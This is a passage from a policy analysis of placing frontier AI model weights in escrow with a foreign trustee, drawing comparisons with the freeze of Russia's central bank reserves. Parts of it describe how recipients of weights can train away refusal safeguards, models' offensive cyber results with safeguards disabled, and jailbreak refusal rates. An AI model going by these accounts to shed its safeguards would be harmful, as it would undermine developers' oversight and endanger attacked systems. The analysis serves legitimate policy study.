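Another reply is that the danger of releasing a model also falls as the model ages, so a host might eventually release an old one. That would help Brazil with continuity but not with anything that required a leading model.

### If frontier development stopped

The calculation depends on rapid progress, which an international agreement might slow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of losing control of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 computational operations and monitored those above 10^22. The coalition would also restrict research into better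 training methods. People could keep using existing AI, and the halt might last for decades.

A model deposited just before such a halt could remain ahead for years. Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, 66 times the proposed limit. If the deposited model took as many, a developer would have to train 66 times more efficiently to match it within the limit. That would take about six years if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, or a little under two if it fell tenfold every year.

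The faster rate is plausible. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the estimated computation. The comparison is only suggestive, because some of that efficiency may have come from imitating the answers of closed models, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. But it does support Finke's point in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that an agreement that limited only computation would not stop progress, because data and methods would keep improving. The MIRI researchers added the restrictions on research for that reason, though these would probably be harder to enforce than a limit on large data centres.

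Even at the faster rate, an 18-day block would use up less than 3% of the deposit's lead instead of 15%. A block as long as Russia's would still outlast the lead. A halt would leave the developer with few new models to deposit, so Washington could no longer end the guarantee just by stopping the updates. It would also increase demand for escrow among states that had given up building their own models.

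But the agreement would make it harder for Brazil to run the model independently. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The twenty-chip cluster in the earlier example would probably exceed that limit. Brazil would have to run the model where inspectors could see how it used the chips, and the coalition might be able to stop Brazil from running it there.

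The halt might also end in stages. Finke expects the signatories to raise the limit gradually. The deposit would age faster after each increase, so a contract could require a new deposit whenever the limit rose. Finke also recommends that any signatory give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken so far. This would give a beneficiary some warning that its old deposit was about to lose value. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, so a state signing an escrow contract now should plan for its deposit to age at the faster rate.

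### A weaker model that keeps improving

Leicht recommends a different kind of insurance. He thinks middle powers such as Brazil cannot build frontier models, because they lack the money, energy, chips and talent, and the leaders are adding computing power too fast for anyone else to catch up. He says they should instead combine domestic models somewhat below the frontier with several agreements to import the best ones. The imports would come from different developers and from data centres at home and abroad, and the government would build its software so that it could switch models easily.

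Leicht describes three risks, each with a different remedy. For example, if a supplier raises its prices, the customer needs to be able to switch to another. If a supplier runs short of computing power, or claims to, the customer needs data centres in several places. He argues that nobody can stockpile AI capability as they would oil, because a model needs computing power every time it runs. An escrow stores the model but not the computing power needed to run it.

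The third risk is a complete cut-off. Leicht considers it unlikely because it would ruin the exporter's reputation, and he thinks no importer can fully protect itself at a reasonable price. He suggests running security-critical systems in protected domestic data centres and keeping a "fast follower", a developer that copies successful frontier methods at lower cost, at home or in a dependable ally. France's Mistral could fill this role for several European states.

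A fast follower keeps releasing better models, while a model already in escrow stays the same. If the follower stays seven months behind the frontier, the escrowed model is better than the follower's for the first seven months after its release. After that, the follower's newest model is better, however long the crisis lasts. The follower also doesn't need Washington's permission for each update.

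Keeping a national AI developer as insurance costs more than storing escrowed weights. Leicht doubts that fast followers will remain viable, because their costs may rise with those of the frontier companies, which take most of the revenue. He worries that governments will force their own hospitals and firms to use a weaker national model to keep its developer in business, or convince themselves that it is about to catch up. He would give such companies limited support that did not come at the expense of imports.

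A follower may also fall further behind during a cut-off. Leicht says that follower companies rely partly on distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. If Washington cut off Brazil and its allies together, their follower would lose access to the American models it learned from. It could learn from a released escrowed model instead, if the release came early enough and the contract allowed it.

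## Does the danger of spreading weights give hosts a stronger reason to refuse?

A government that blocks a release of weights can claim to be preventing a disaster. The EU also gave security reasons for freezing Russia's reserves, but a host of weights would have a better argument in one respect, because no later order could bring back a dangerous model once it was released.

### Why a release is final

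A state that distrusts the owner of frozen money can release the money slowly. Under an interim nuclear deal of November 2013, Iran received $4.2 billion of its restricted funds in eight instalments over about six months, and two of the payments depended on confirmation that it had diluted part of its enriched uranium. In 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iranian money move from South Korea to Qatar on the condition that Iran spend it only on humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American and Qatari officials reportedly agreed to stop Iran from using the money.

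Instalments don't work for weights. A trustee could send the file in twelve parts, but the first eleven would be useless until the twelfth completed the model. The model could also spread further. If Brazil gave a copy to a contractor and a criminal group stole it from there, all three would have the full model.

Whoever receives the weights might not have the developer's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run filters, watch for misuse and ban users. AISI points out that the filters, monitoring and bans require control over access, which a developer loses once someone else holds the weights. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but the new holder can often train them away easily. According to *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident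 when they retrain it, and standard tests often miss the change. Brazil could do this while adapting a model to its own legal system.

### What the models can do without safeguards

A host therefore has to consider what a model can do with its safeguards removed. Much more evidence on this has emerged since June 2026, especially for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treats their shared model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

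In a defensive exercise on a crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists using the model did better than all three teams that included specialists. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. But in a separate trial about catastrophic attacks, every plan had critical gaps, and nobody tested the model's biological designs in a laboratory. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from new weapons was low, though higher than for any of its previous models.

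The cyber results are stronger, and some of them come from outside the companies. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the older one in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. The newer model's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

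The simulated network had no security team watching it, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a fairly good guide to what a recipient of the weights could do, though a poor one to what ordinary customers can do.

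OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first of the company's models to get that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found such flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement should do little to reassure a host, because it depends largely on training that anyone holding the weights could try to undo.

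These findings make a host's fear of cyberattacks credible. The biological evidence is more mixed, because the model helped experts considerably but its attack plans still failed.

### When refusing makes sense

Let p be the chance that a release leads to serious misuse, H the harm that misuse would do, and B what the host would lose by breaking the guarantee, such as trust and business. A host that weighs only these should refuse when p × H is greater than B. It should count only misuse that would not happen without the release.

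Suppose a host holds €12 billion of another state's money. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner would spend the money on weapons, and that those weapons would do €6 billion of damage. The same host also has a trustee holding a frontier model. It thinks there is a 3% chance of serious misuse, which would do €100 billion of damage on average. Breaking either guarantee would cost the host €1.5 billion. All these figures are invented.

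| Release | p | H | p × H | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, all at once | 30% | €6 billion | €1.8 billion | €1.5 billion | Refuse |
| Money, €1 billion a month | 30% | €1 billion | €0.3 billion | €1.5 billion | Release |
| Weights | 3% | €100 billion | €3 billion | €1.5 billion | Refuse |

The second row assumes that the host notices the weapons purchases after two payments and stops paying. By then the owner has received a sixth of the money and can do a sixth of the damage. A patient owner could save the early payments and buy its weapons after the last one, so instalments help less if the host cannot see what happens to the money or freeze it again.

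In the third row, misuse is a tenth as likely as in the first, but the host still has more reason to refuse because H is almost seventeen times as large. Most of that H could come from a very unlikely event. Suppose nine out of ten serious misuses would cost €10 billion and the tenth would cost €910 billion. The average is then €100 billion, and the rare disaster accounts for 91% of it. A host that thought the disaster impossible would expect every misuse to cost €10 billion. Its p × H would be only €0.3 billion, so it should release the weights.

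Spreading frontier weights could do more harm than releasing money, but the evidence for that harm is weaker. The host can use past wars to estimate what €12 billion of weapons might do. It has no comparable record for frontier weights, so its decision depends on its beliefs about a kind of event that has never happened.

The host's decision also depends on whose harm it counts. The EU said that Russia's money would pay for attacks on EU members. A stolen model could be used against anyone, and Singapore might expect only 2% of the damage to fall on itself. Its own expected loss would then be €60 million, far below the €1.5 billion cost of refusing. A host that counts only harm to itself might therefore release a model that it would withhold if it counted harm to the whole world.

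### Money can pay for weapons too

Governments have long treated money as dangerous in the wrong hands. In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered all states to freeze the funds of people and organisations involved in North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, and it did the same for Iran's. In a state with scientists and factories, enough money could contribute to more harm than today's AI models can. So the dangers of money and weights differ in degree, and they differ less for a rich state with a weapons programme than for a criminal group that could never buy the skills a model would give it.

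Refusing can also cause harm, because defenders use the same models to find flaws in their systems before attackers do. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue in *Access is Not Safety* that Europe is vulnerable without access to Mythos, which would give it a chance to protect its critical software. If releasing the weights would help Brazil prevent attacks, the host should subtract that benefit from p × H. In the example, preventing an expected €1.6 billion of damage would reduce the €3 billion to €1.4 billion and make release the better choice.

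### Reducing the danger without refusing

Releasing a model's weights adds less danger once anyone can download a comparable model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI expects that open-weight models may match the Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from a survey of policy options by the US agency NTIA, notes that American restrictions would not remove the risk if other countries allowed weights to be published.

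Suppose a release adds a 0.5% chance of serious misuse for every month in which there is no free equivalent. With six months left, the total is the 3% in the table. With three months left, it is 1.5%, the level at which the host should be indifferent, so the host could justify waiting about three months before releasing the weights. But waiting makes a release safer largely because free models catch up, which also makes the weights less useful to Brazil. If Brazil's advantage over free models shrank steadily to nothing over the six months, a three-month wait would lose it three quarters of the benefit.

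Vetting the beneficiary in advance, as the international nuclear fuel bank does, can reduce p without that loss. Suppose the 3% consists of a 0.5% chance that Brazil itself misuses the model, a 0.5% chance that an insider passes it on, and a 2% chance that somebody steals it. Inspectors approve Brazil's data centre and staff, which lowers the risk from insiders to 0.1% and from theft to 0.4%. The total is now 1%, so p × H is €1 billion and the host should release the weights. Most of the reduction comes from better protection against theft, while the risk that Brazil itself misuses the model stays at 0.5%.

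Even a well-guarded copy adds some risk. But Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could already have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The host should therefore ask how much Brazil's copy adds to that risk. If Brazil's security is as good as Anthropic's, it may not add much.

The trustee could also keep the weights and run the model for Brazil as a service. Anthropic sells Fable and Mythos this way. When Fable's filters detect a request about certain dangerous subjects, an older model can answer instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for their September successor. A trustee could give Brazilian offices the filtered version and a few approved security teams the unfiltered one.

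A service is the closest equivalent to paying out money in instalments. The host can watch how Brazil uses the service and stop it if something goes wrong, so the host doesn't have to predict everything on the first day. A cautious host could keep most of its promise this way.

This arrangement would leave Brazil dependent on a Singaporean off switch instead of an American one. The trustee would also need its own chips and staff who could maintain the filters. OpenAI has a round-the-clock team to deal with new ways around its safeguards, but the trustee would have no such help if Washington forbade the developer to provide it. Brazil might accept a service as a temporary substitute for the weights, but a contract that offered only a service would barely count as escrow.

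### The models most worth guaranteeing

Brazil would pay for a guarantee mainly to get abilities that free models lack. One of the most valuable is finding software flaws, which also gives the host its best reason to refuse.

The parties cannot easily put a model's useful abilities in escrow without its dangerous ones. A trustee with Fable's weights, for example, would also have Mythos's abilities, since the two differ mainly in filters outside the weights. A developer could make a version with the dangerous knowledge removed, but that would take extra work and might also remove what Brazil wanted, because a model that knows nothing about attacks is not much use for defending a network.

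Most hosts would therefore insist on a safety exception, a clause that lets them withhold the weights if release would be too dangerous. Without one, many would refuse the deposit. But a host could also invoke the clause when its real reason for withholding the weights was a trade dispute or pressure from the US government.

In the example, the host should release the weights if p is 1.4% and refuse if it is 1.6%. No existing test can measure the chance of future misuse that precisely, so a host that wanted to refuse could choose the higher figure, and it would be hard to prove that the host was lying. The June 2026 directive is a warning, since Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think the stated reason for it turned out to be overstated.

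Secrecy makes such claims harder to check. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order of June 2026 that gives the government voluntary early access to certain models, which are determined by a classified threshold. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose power to demand access rests on a published law, and asks who sets such limits, by what criteria, and what recourse there is for those they exclude. If an escrow agreement relied on a classified threshold, Brazil could not know at signing whether the host would ever have to release anything.

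Trade law has had the same problem for decades. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a state break its commitments when it considers this necessary for its essential security in certain circumstances, such as war. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could check whether those circumstances existed and whether the state's measures had a plausible connection to them. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its steel tariffs. The United States kept the tariffs and appealed to a body that had no judges left. Outside review can therefore expose a weak excuse without changing what the state does.

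### What international law requires of a host

Existing international rules on weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, would only partly support a host's claim that they required it to refuse.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, forbids every UN member to help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires members to control exports and re-exports of "related materials". These include technology that could help someone design or make such weapons, if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on a national control list. Model weights fit this definition poorly. The United States had them on its control list but removed them in November 2026. A host that put weights on its own list would have a better argument. Even then, the resolution leaves states considerable freedom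 over how to control exports, so Singapore could probably comply by licensing the release and inspecting Brazil's security.

The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons forbid their members to help anyone make such weapons. The ban covers help of any kind, so it can apply to model weights even though the drafters never thought of them. If Singapore knew that Brazil wanted the model for a weapons programme, it would have to refuse. But a general suspicion that someone might misuse the model would not obviously be enough. The biological weapons treaty also calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and Brazil could cite that in reply.

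Neither the resolution nor the two treaties deals with cyberattacks, where the evidence of danger is strongest. The closest rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Since 2013 its list has included software specially designed to create, control or deliver programs that break into computers. A general-purpose model can do some of this work but isn't specially designed for it. The arrangement is also voluntary, and each member decides whether to allow an export. Singapore isn't a member, though it bases its control list largely on the lists of such groups.

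A host could therefore cite a binding duty to refuse if it had good evidence of a chemical or biological weapons programme. In most other cases it would be choosing to refuse, and would mislead Brazil if it claimed that international law required it to.

The contract could reflect this with one exception for binding international duties, including any Security Council sanctions on Brazil, and a narrower one for new dangers. Such sanctions would be hard to use as a pretext because neither Singapore nor Washington could impose them alone. They need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

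### Limiting the safety exception

The best time to argue about a model's danger is before anyone deposits it. If the host's experts test the model then and find it too dangerous, Brazil loses a contract but not a guarantee it was relying on. A 2024 primer by the Carnegie Endowment describes a suitable method, the if-then commitment, in which the parties agree in advance that certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain ability. An escrow contract could require, for example, that a model able to break into hardened networks go only to a data centre that has passed a named security inspection.

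Tests at deposit will miss some dangers, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. The primer notes that a model may show an ability only when someone prompts it differently, retrains it or gives it more tools. Tests also become outdated. AISI spent five months building and securing the network that the Astra models took over, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A host would therefore have good reason to worry if it could never reconsider its decision.

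The contract could let the host reconsider only if it had new evidence about the deposited model or Brazil's security. The host could not rely on facts that its experts knew at deposit, or on a general feeling that AI had become more dangerous. The parties could still disagree, but there would be much less to dispute than under a clause allowing refusal whenever release seemed unsafe.

Somebody other than the host should judge the new evidence. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly ran the July test of Kimi K3 before its developer had published the weights (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Two governments can therefore test a model together in time to inform a decision. But CAISI is part of the US government, so Brazil would be unlikely to accept it as the judge in a dispute with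 Washington. A panel with one member chosen by Brazil, one by Singapore and a third by those two members would be fairer.

The contract should also limit the assessor to reporting whether the new evidence is real and how much it changes the earlier findings. The arbitrator should decide on release, because an institute that studies dangers has strong reason to err towards caution and no reason to care whether Singapore keeps its promise.

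Even a quick assessment takes time that Brazil may not have. OpenAI, testing its own model with its own staff, announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and confirmed the rating 25 days later. With a four-month lead over free models, Brazil would keep about 41% of the benefit after the thirty-day trigger and two weeks of arbitration. A further two-week safety review would reduce that to about 28%. The assessor should therefore work at the same time as the arbitrator, and the trustee should release the weights if the assessor misses the deadline. A deadline alone would favour whichever side gained from an unfinished assessment, so it works best if most of the testing took place at deposit.

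These clauses can't stop a host that is determined to refuse, because its own law can override the contract. They can only make a false excuse easier to recognise. Another clause would help by requiring a host that invoked the exception to let the trustee run the model for Brazil as a filtered service in the meantime. A host that was really worried about the weights spreading should be willing to do this, because the weights would stay in the vault. If it refused the service too, it would have to give another reason. It could still say that the filters might fail, as the US government did about Fable, but an assessor could test that claim much more easily than a prediction about what thieves might do with stolen weights.

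## Who owns the asset, and what does a host gain or lose by holding it back?

A host that blocks a release on a weak excuse breaks a promise to Brazil but takes nothing Brazil owns, whereas the EU's freeze kept Russia from using its own property. Brazil would therefore have a weaker case in court than Russia, and even Russia's case has not yet won it any money. The host's gains and losses are probably a better guide to what it will do. Blocked weights earn no interest, which makes holding them back less attractive, but the host could copy them without anyone noticing, and a trustee of weights may have little business to lose.

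### What ownership has been worth to Russia

The Central Bank of Russia can go to court as an owner. In February 2026 it asked the EU's General Court to annul the December 2025 regulation. According to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026), the bank's main arguments are that the regulation breaches its property rights, restricts its access to justice and violates sovereign immunity.

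Sovereign immunity limits the power of one state's courts over another state and its property. A creditor that wins a judgment against a foreign state can sometimes seize property the state uses for business, but central bank property has special protection. Article 21 of the 2004 *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* lists such property, along with military property and embassy bank accounts, as property that courts may not treat as commercial. The treaty has had too few ratifications to be in force for most of the time since 2004, but many national laws give central banks similar protection.

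This protection may not apply to a freeze. Article 1 of the United Nations text covers immunity from "the jurisdiction of the courts of another State", and the Council, which is not a court, ordered the freeze. Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law also protects state property from governments and legislatures. If it doesn't, the central bank's immunity stops Russia's creditors from taking the money but doesn't stop the EU from holding it.

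The central bank has had more success in Russia. It sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025, and in May 2026 the court awarded it 18.17 trillion roubles, or about $249 billion according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Euroclear lost its third-instance appeal on 22 October. But EU law does not recognise the judgment, and Berliner Zeitung notes that the ruling gives Russia no direct access to the reserves.

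Russia could try to enforce the award in a third country, but under an EU rule change of 23 July 2026, EU courts can in some circumstances order a claimant to stop enforcing a Russian judgment in any jurisdiction. Expert's *ЦБ обвинил Евросоюз в изменении законов ради вмешательства в спор с Euroclear* (2026) reports that a claimant who disobeys faces a financial penalty in proportion to the possible damage. The central bank challenged the change in September. It also asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear for documents that might show the company had helped to shape the new rule. The court will hear that request in February and March 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents*.

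An owner can evidently cause a custodian a lot of trouble, but Russia is suing in a legal system whose lawmakers can change the rules during the case.

### What Brazil could claim

The developer owns the deposited weights, as far as anyone can own them. It is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers that a computer found during training, so the developer relies largely on contracts and on trade secret law, which protects information only while it stays secret. Until the trigger occurs, Brazil has only a conditional claim to the weights.

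Russia both owns the reserves and is harmed by the freeze. In an escrow, the owner and the harmed party would be different. The developer has the stronger legal title but may welcome the block because it keeps the model secret. Brazil is harmed but has only a contract, and the trustee can reply that Singaporean law forbade it to perform the contract. Brazil's claim would resemble that of Legion LegalTech, whose contract did not keep Fable running in June 2026.

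Singapore could also act before Brazil's right becomes unconditional. If it barred the arbitrator from confirming the trigger, Brazil might never acquire an unconditional right, and Singapore could argue that it had taken nothing. The contract should therefore make the right unconditional after thirty days without access, so that the arbitrator only certifies that this has happened.

State immunity would not help Brazil much, because the weights do not belong to a state. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors could ask a court to treat the deposit as a company asset. Brazil would need a contract, and probably a host-state law, that put its right ahead of the creditors' claims.

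A treaty could improve Brazil's position without changing who owns the weights. If Singapore promised Brazil by treaty not to obstruct a release, blocking one would breach a duty owed to Brazil itself, and Brazil could take Singapore to the tribunal named in the treaty. But host states can refuse to enforce a tribunal's decision. The Ukrainian advocacy group ICUV describes an EU measure of July 2025 that stops EU courts from recognising or enforcing awards in investor-state disputes over EU sanctions. Brazil should therefore ask Singapore to deposit money in a third country, from which the tribunal could pay Brazil if Singapore broke its promise.

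Alternatively, the developer could sell Brazil one encrypted copy outright, with a permanent licence to use it, and leave only the key in escrow. A host that seized this copy would be taking a state's property. Brazil could have its central bank own the copy, since Article 21 protects all central bank property, not only money. A court might regard that as a trick. Even if it worked, it would protect the copy only from courts, which is the only protection Russia's reserves have now.

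A host might still be more reluctant to hold back a copy of the weights if another state owned it. If Singapore stopped a company from performing a contract, other governments could treat the matter as a commercial dispute. But if it took a copy that belonged to Brazil, every state with property in Singapore would have reason to ask whether its own was safe.

### What frozen money earns

Holding Russia's money has been profitable. The blocked cash at Euroclear earned €821 million in 2022, €4.4 billion in 2023, €6.9 billion in 2024 and €5 billion in 2025, according to Interfax's *Euroclear's income from frozen Russian assets down 23% in Q1* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it earned another €3.6 billion, bringing the total to almost €21 billion.

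Most of the profit now goes to Ukraine. The EU's 2024 rules, as Lexaris reproduces them, require depositories with more than €1 million of the central bank's assets to pay 99.7% of the net profits they have made on the accumulating cash since 15 February 2024. Euroclear has made five payments since July 2024, totalling about €8 billion. By the end of September, it had set aside €2.4 billion of its 2026 earnings for the same purpose.

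The host state also takes a share. Belga News Agency's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026) reports that the assets earned €1.13 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which €744 million was for the EU and €270 million went to Belgium in tax. Belgium says it uses this tax revenue to support Ukraine, so the freeze is not making the government rich. But if the freeze ended, Belgium and the EU would have to find that money elsewhere.

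The principal has attracted claims as well. Under an EU regulation of February 2026, Ukraine will repay its EU loan only after Russia pays reparations. Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* (2026) reports that the EU reserved a right to draw on the frozen assets to service that debt in the meantime. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2025) examines whether victims with judgments from the European Court of Human Rights could collect from the reserves in Belgium, France or the United Kingdom, a route it calls untested. Everyone who hopes to be paid from the money has a reason to oppose its return, and their number has grown during the freeze.

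A blocked model produces no income as long as the trustee keeps to the rules. It cannot service a loan, and victims cannot divide it among themselves. Singapore could still use it as leverage, for example by offering to release it once Brazil settled its dispute with the United States. But the offer would lose most of its force within months, as free models caught up. Escrow is safer than reserves in this respect because the host has less and less reason to keep blocking the weights.

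### Copying that nobody notices

The host can also profit from the weights by copying them. If someone at Euroclear took €1 billion of Russia's money, a balance would be missing, and Euroclear's books would no longer match those of the banks and depositories it deals with. Even lawful use of the income appears in Euroclear's quarterly reports. Copying the weights, however, leaves the original file unchanged. Singapore's intelligence service could run the copy on its own chips for years, and Brazil and the developer might never find out.

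Suppose, using invented figures, that secretly using the asset is worth €200 million to the host and that being caught would cost it €1 billion in compensation and lost trust. If the host is nearly certain to be caught, as with money, the theft costs it five times what it gains. If the chance of being caught copying model weights is 10%, the expected penalty is €100 million, so copying is profitable. To deter it, safeguards would have to raise that chance above 20% or make the copy less useful.

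A host can secretly copy the weights without blocking access to them. A host that does so has a reason to keep its promises to Brazil, because each escrow deposit brings it a newer model and an open refusal would end the supply. The developer bears the loss, while Brazil loses little from the copying itself, so the developer should pay for the safeguards and have the right to inspect them.

The best safeguard is to give Singapore only an encrypted file, split the decryption key, and keep the shares elsewhere. The protection ends if the trustee has to run the model as a service for Brazil, because the weights must then be decrypted on machines in Singapore. Protected chips would reduce that risk, but existing ones may not withstand attacks by a determined state, as Aarne and Petrie warned.

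If the parties want a readable copy in storage, they need to be able to detect copying. The trustee could keep the file on a few numbered drives in a sealed room without a network connection. Nobody could enter without one guard chosen by the developer and one chosen by Brazil, and cameras would send their recordings abroad. Inspectors would arrive unannounced to count the drives and check the seals. A thief who wanted the weights quickly would have to remove or open a drive, which inspectors could notice. If the only other way to get the weights out were a very slow cable, copying them would take months, giving inspectors several chances to detect it.

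Inspectors could not detect copying by checking the file's hash, because copying a file does not change its hash. They also could not prove that no copy exists, since an insider might have made one before the room was sealed. The developer could give each trustee a slightly different version and so trace a leaked copy to its source, but this would not catch a host that kept its copy secret. Encrypting the file and keeping the key elsewhere avoids most of these problems, so giving the host a readable copy makes sense only if the parties fear the key holders more than the host.

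### What the freeze has cost Euroclear

Sanctions and Russia's countermeasures also cost Euroclear €233 million directly between January and September 2026, according to its nine-month report as quoted by the Kyiv Independent. That includes €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. It lost another €27 million in business income. Together, the direct costs and lost income equal about 7% of what the Russian assets earned in the same period.

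The Moscow award is potentially far worse. It is about €200 billion, some 22 times Euroclear's core capital of €9.2 billion, so the company could not survive paying it in full. Investors do not seem to expect Euroclear to have to do so. In July the rating agency Fitch kept Euroclear's rating at AA and called the legal and liquidity risks from the central bank's assets remote over the next 12 to 18 months.

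A trustee of weights would have no interest income to pay its lawyers with. If it earned a fee of €5 million a year, nine months of legal costs at a tenth of Euroclear's direct costs would use up more than four years of fees. Such a trustee might give in to whichever side threatened to sue it first. The escrow therefore needs a legal fund, held outside the host state, that the parties fill at the start.

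Euroclear's larger worry is its reputation as a custodian. Valérie Urbain, its chief executive, said in November that investors now ask her whether Europe still respects the rule of law, according to Vedomosti's *Euroclear предупредил об угрозе оттока инвестиций из Европы из-за активов РФ* (2026). She warned that transferring the Russian assets to the EU or a special entity could drive deposits out of Europe.

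After more than four years of the freeze, Euroclear's business figures show no sign of such flight or of damage to its main business. It had more than €45 trillion in custody at the end of June, and its adjusted net profit for the half-year had risen by 12%. Rising markets could hide some departures, though, and the total does not show what central banks have done. Urbain's warning also concerned a transfer of the assets, which has not happened and which Euroclear has an interest in preventing.

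### What a trustee of weights would have at stake

Euroclear's very large business depends on its reputation. The frozen Russian assets are less than half a percent of what it holds, and the owners of the rest can see how it treats those assets. A trustee set up for one escrow has no other clients to lose. If Brazil paid it €10 million a year for ten years, a refusal on the first day would cost the trustee at most €100 million in fees. Breaking the guarantee in the earlier example cost the host €1.5 billion, but a host with only a small trustee at risk might lose much less.

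The parties could make a refusal more expensive by having one trustee serve many states. If twenty beneficiaries each paid the same fee, a refusal that drove away the other nineteen would cost up to €1.9 billion. The trustee would still need vaults in several countries, so that one order could not block every release. An established bank or arbitration centre would also have more to lose than a new company. Singapore earns money from foreigners who trust it to settle their disputes, and a government that valued this business might hesitate to interfere with a release.

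Otherwise, a refusal would mostly damage the agreement that the escrow supports. If Brazil had promised not to build frontier models in return for guaranteed access, a refusal would give it good reason to start building them. That would harm the states that wanted Brazil's restraint. Singapore would be harmed only if it was one of those states, so a host that belongs to the agreement has more to lose from breaking it than a neutral host hired from outside. But a member is also more likely to take the developer's side.

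Brazil's threat to build is not very strong either, because few states could afford a leading data centre. A group of beneficiaries that would all leave the agreement together could make the threat more credible, and the host would then have to consider the whole group's reaction.

### Can any deposit restrain a leading state?

The parties might instead ask the United States to deposit something valuable, which it would forfeit if it interfered with the release. Patell and Guest analyse such deposits in a harder case, in which its AI could give the United States overwhelming power over every rival. They call the deposit a reducible cost, which a state gives up in advance and recovers by behaving well. The deposit works only if it is worth more to the state than anything the state would gain by breaking its word.

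Powerful AI could change that comparison after a government makes the deposit. One trillion dollars is about 3% of a $30 trillion economy. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be only 0.3% of it, while the gains from dominating other countries might have grown enormously. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government willing to dominate the world seems unlikely to hold back for fear of losing artefacts.

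Concern for its reputation might not restrain it either. Patell and Guest point out that other states punish a broken promise in later dealings, which a state with such AI might no longer need. Its intentions could also change once it had the power, so even a sincere promise today would be little evidence of how a later government would act.

Weights are an even worse deposit for this purpose than money. When a trustee releases them, the developer keeps its own copies and loses only exclusive control. A United States with powerful AI would probably also have a much better model by then. The holder also could not deter an attack by threatening to destroy the weights, as it could with money or chips, because destroying them would keep the model from Brazil, which is what the United States would want. Encrypted copies in Brazil would survive the attack, but they would be useless if the United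 States also destroyed enough of the key shares.

Unlike a payment, a release would still give Brazil some of the capability that made the United States so powerful, and a recent enough model might help it catch up. Patell and Guest likewise think a deposit could give rivals time to develop their own AI. But free models are only months behind, so an escrowed model would narrow the gap only if the leading state had not moved far beyond the models it deposited.

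Patell and Guest stress that this is the most demanding case. Nobody knows whether AI can give one state that much power, and a rival that doubts it can may accept a weaker assurance. Brazil is more likely to face a dispute over trade or sanctions with a United States that still needs customers and allies. A deposit of ordinary size could matter in that dispute, provided someone other than the United States decided when it was forfeited.

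## Which other precedents fit escrowed weights better?

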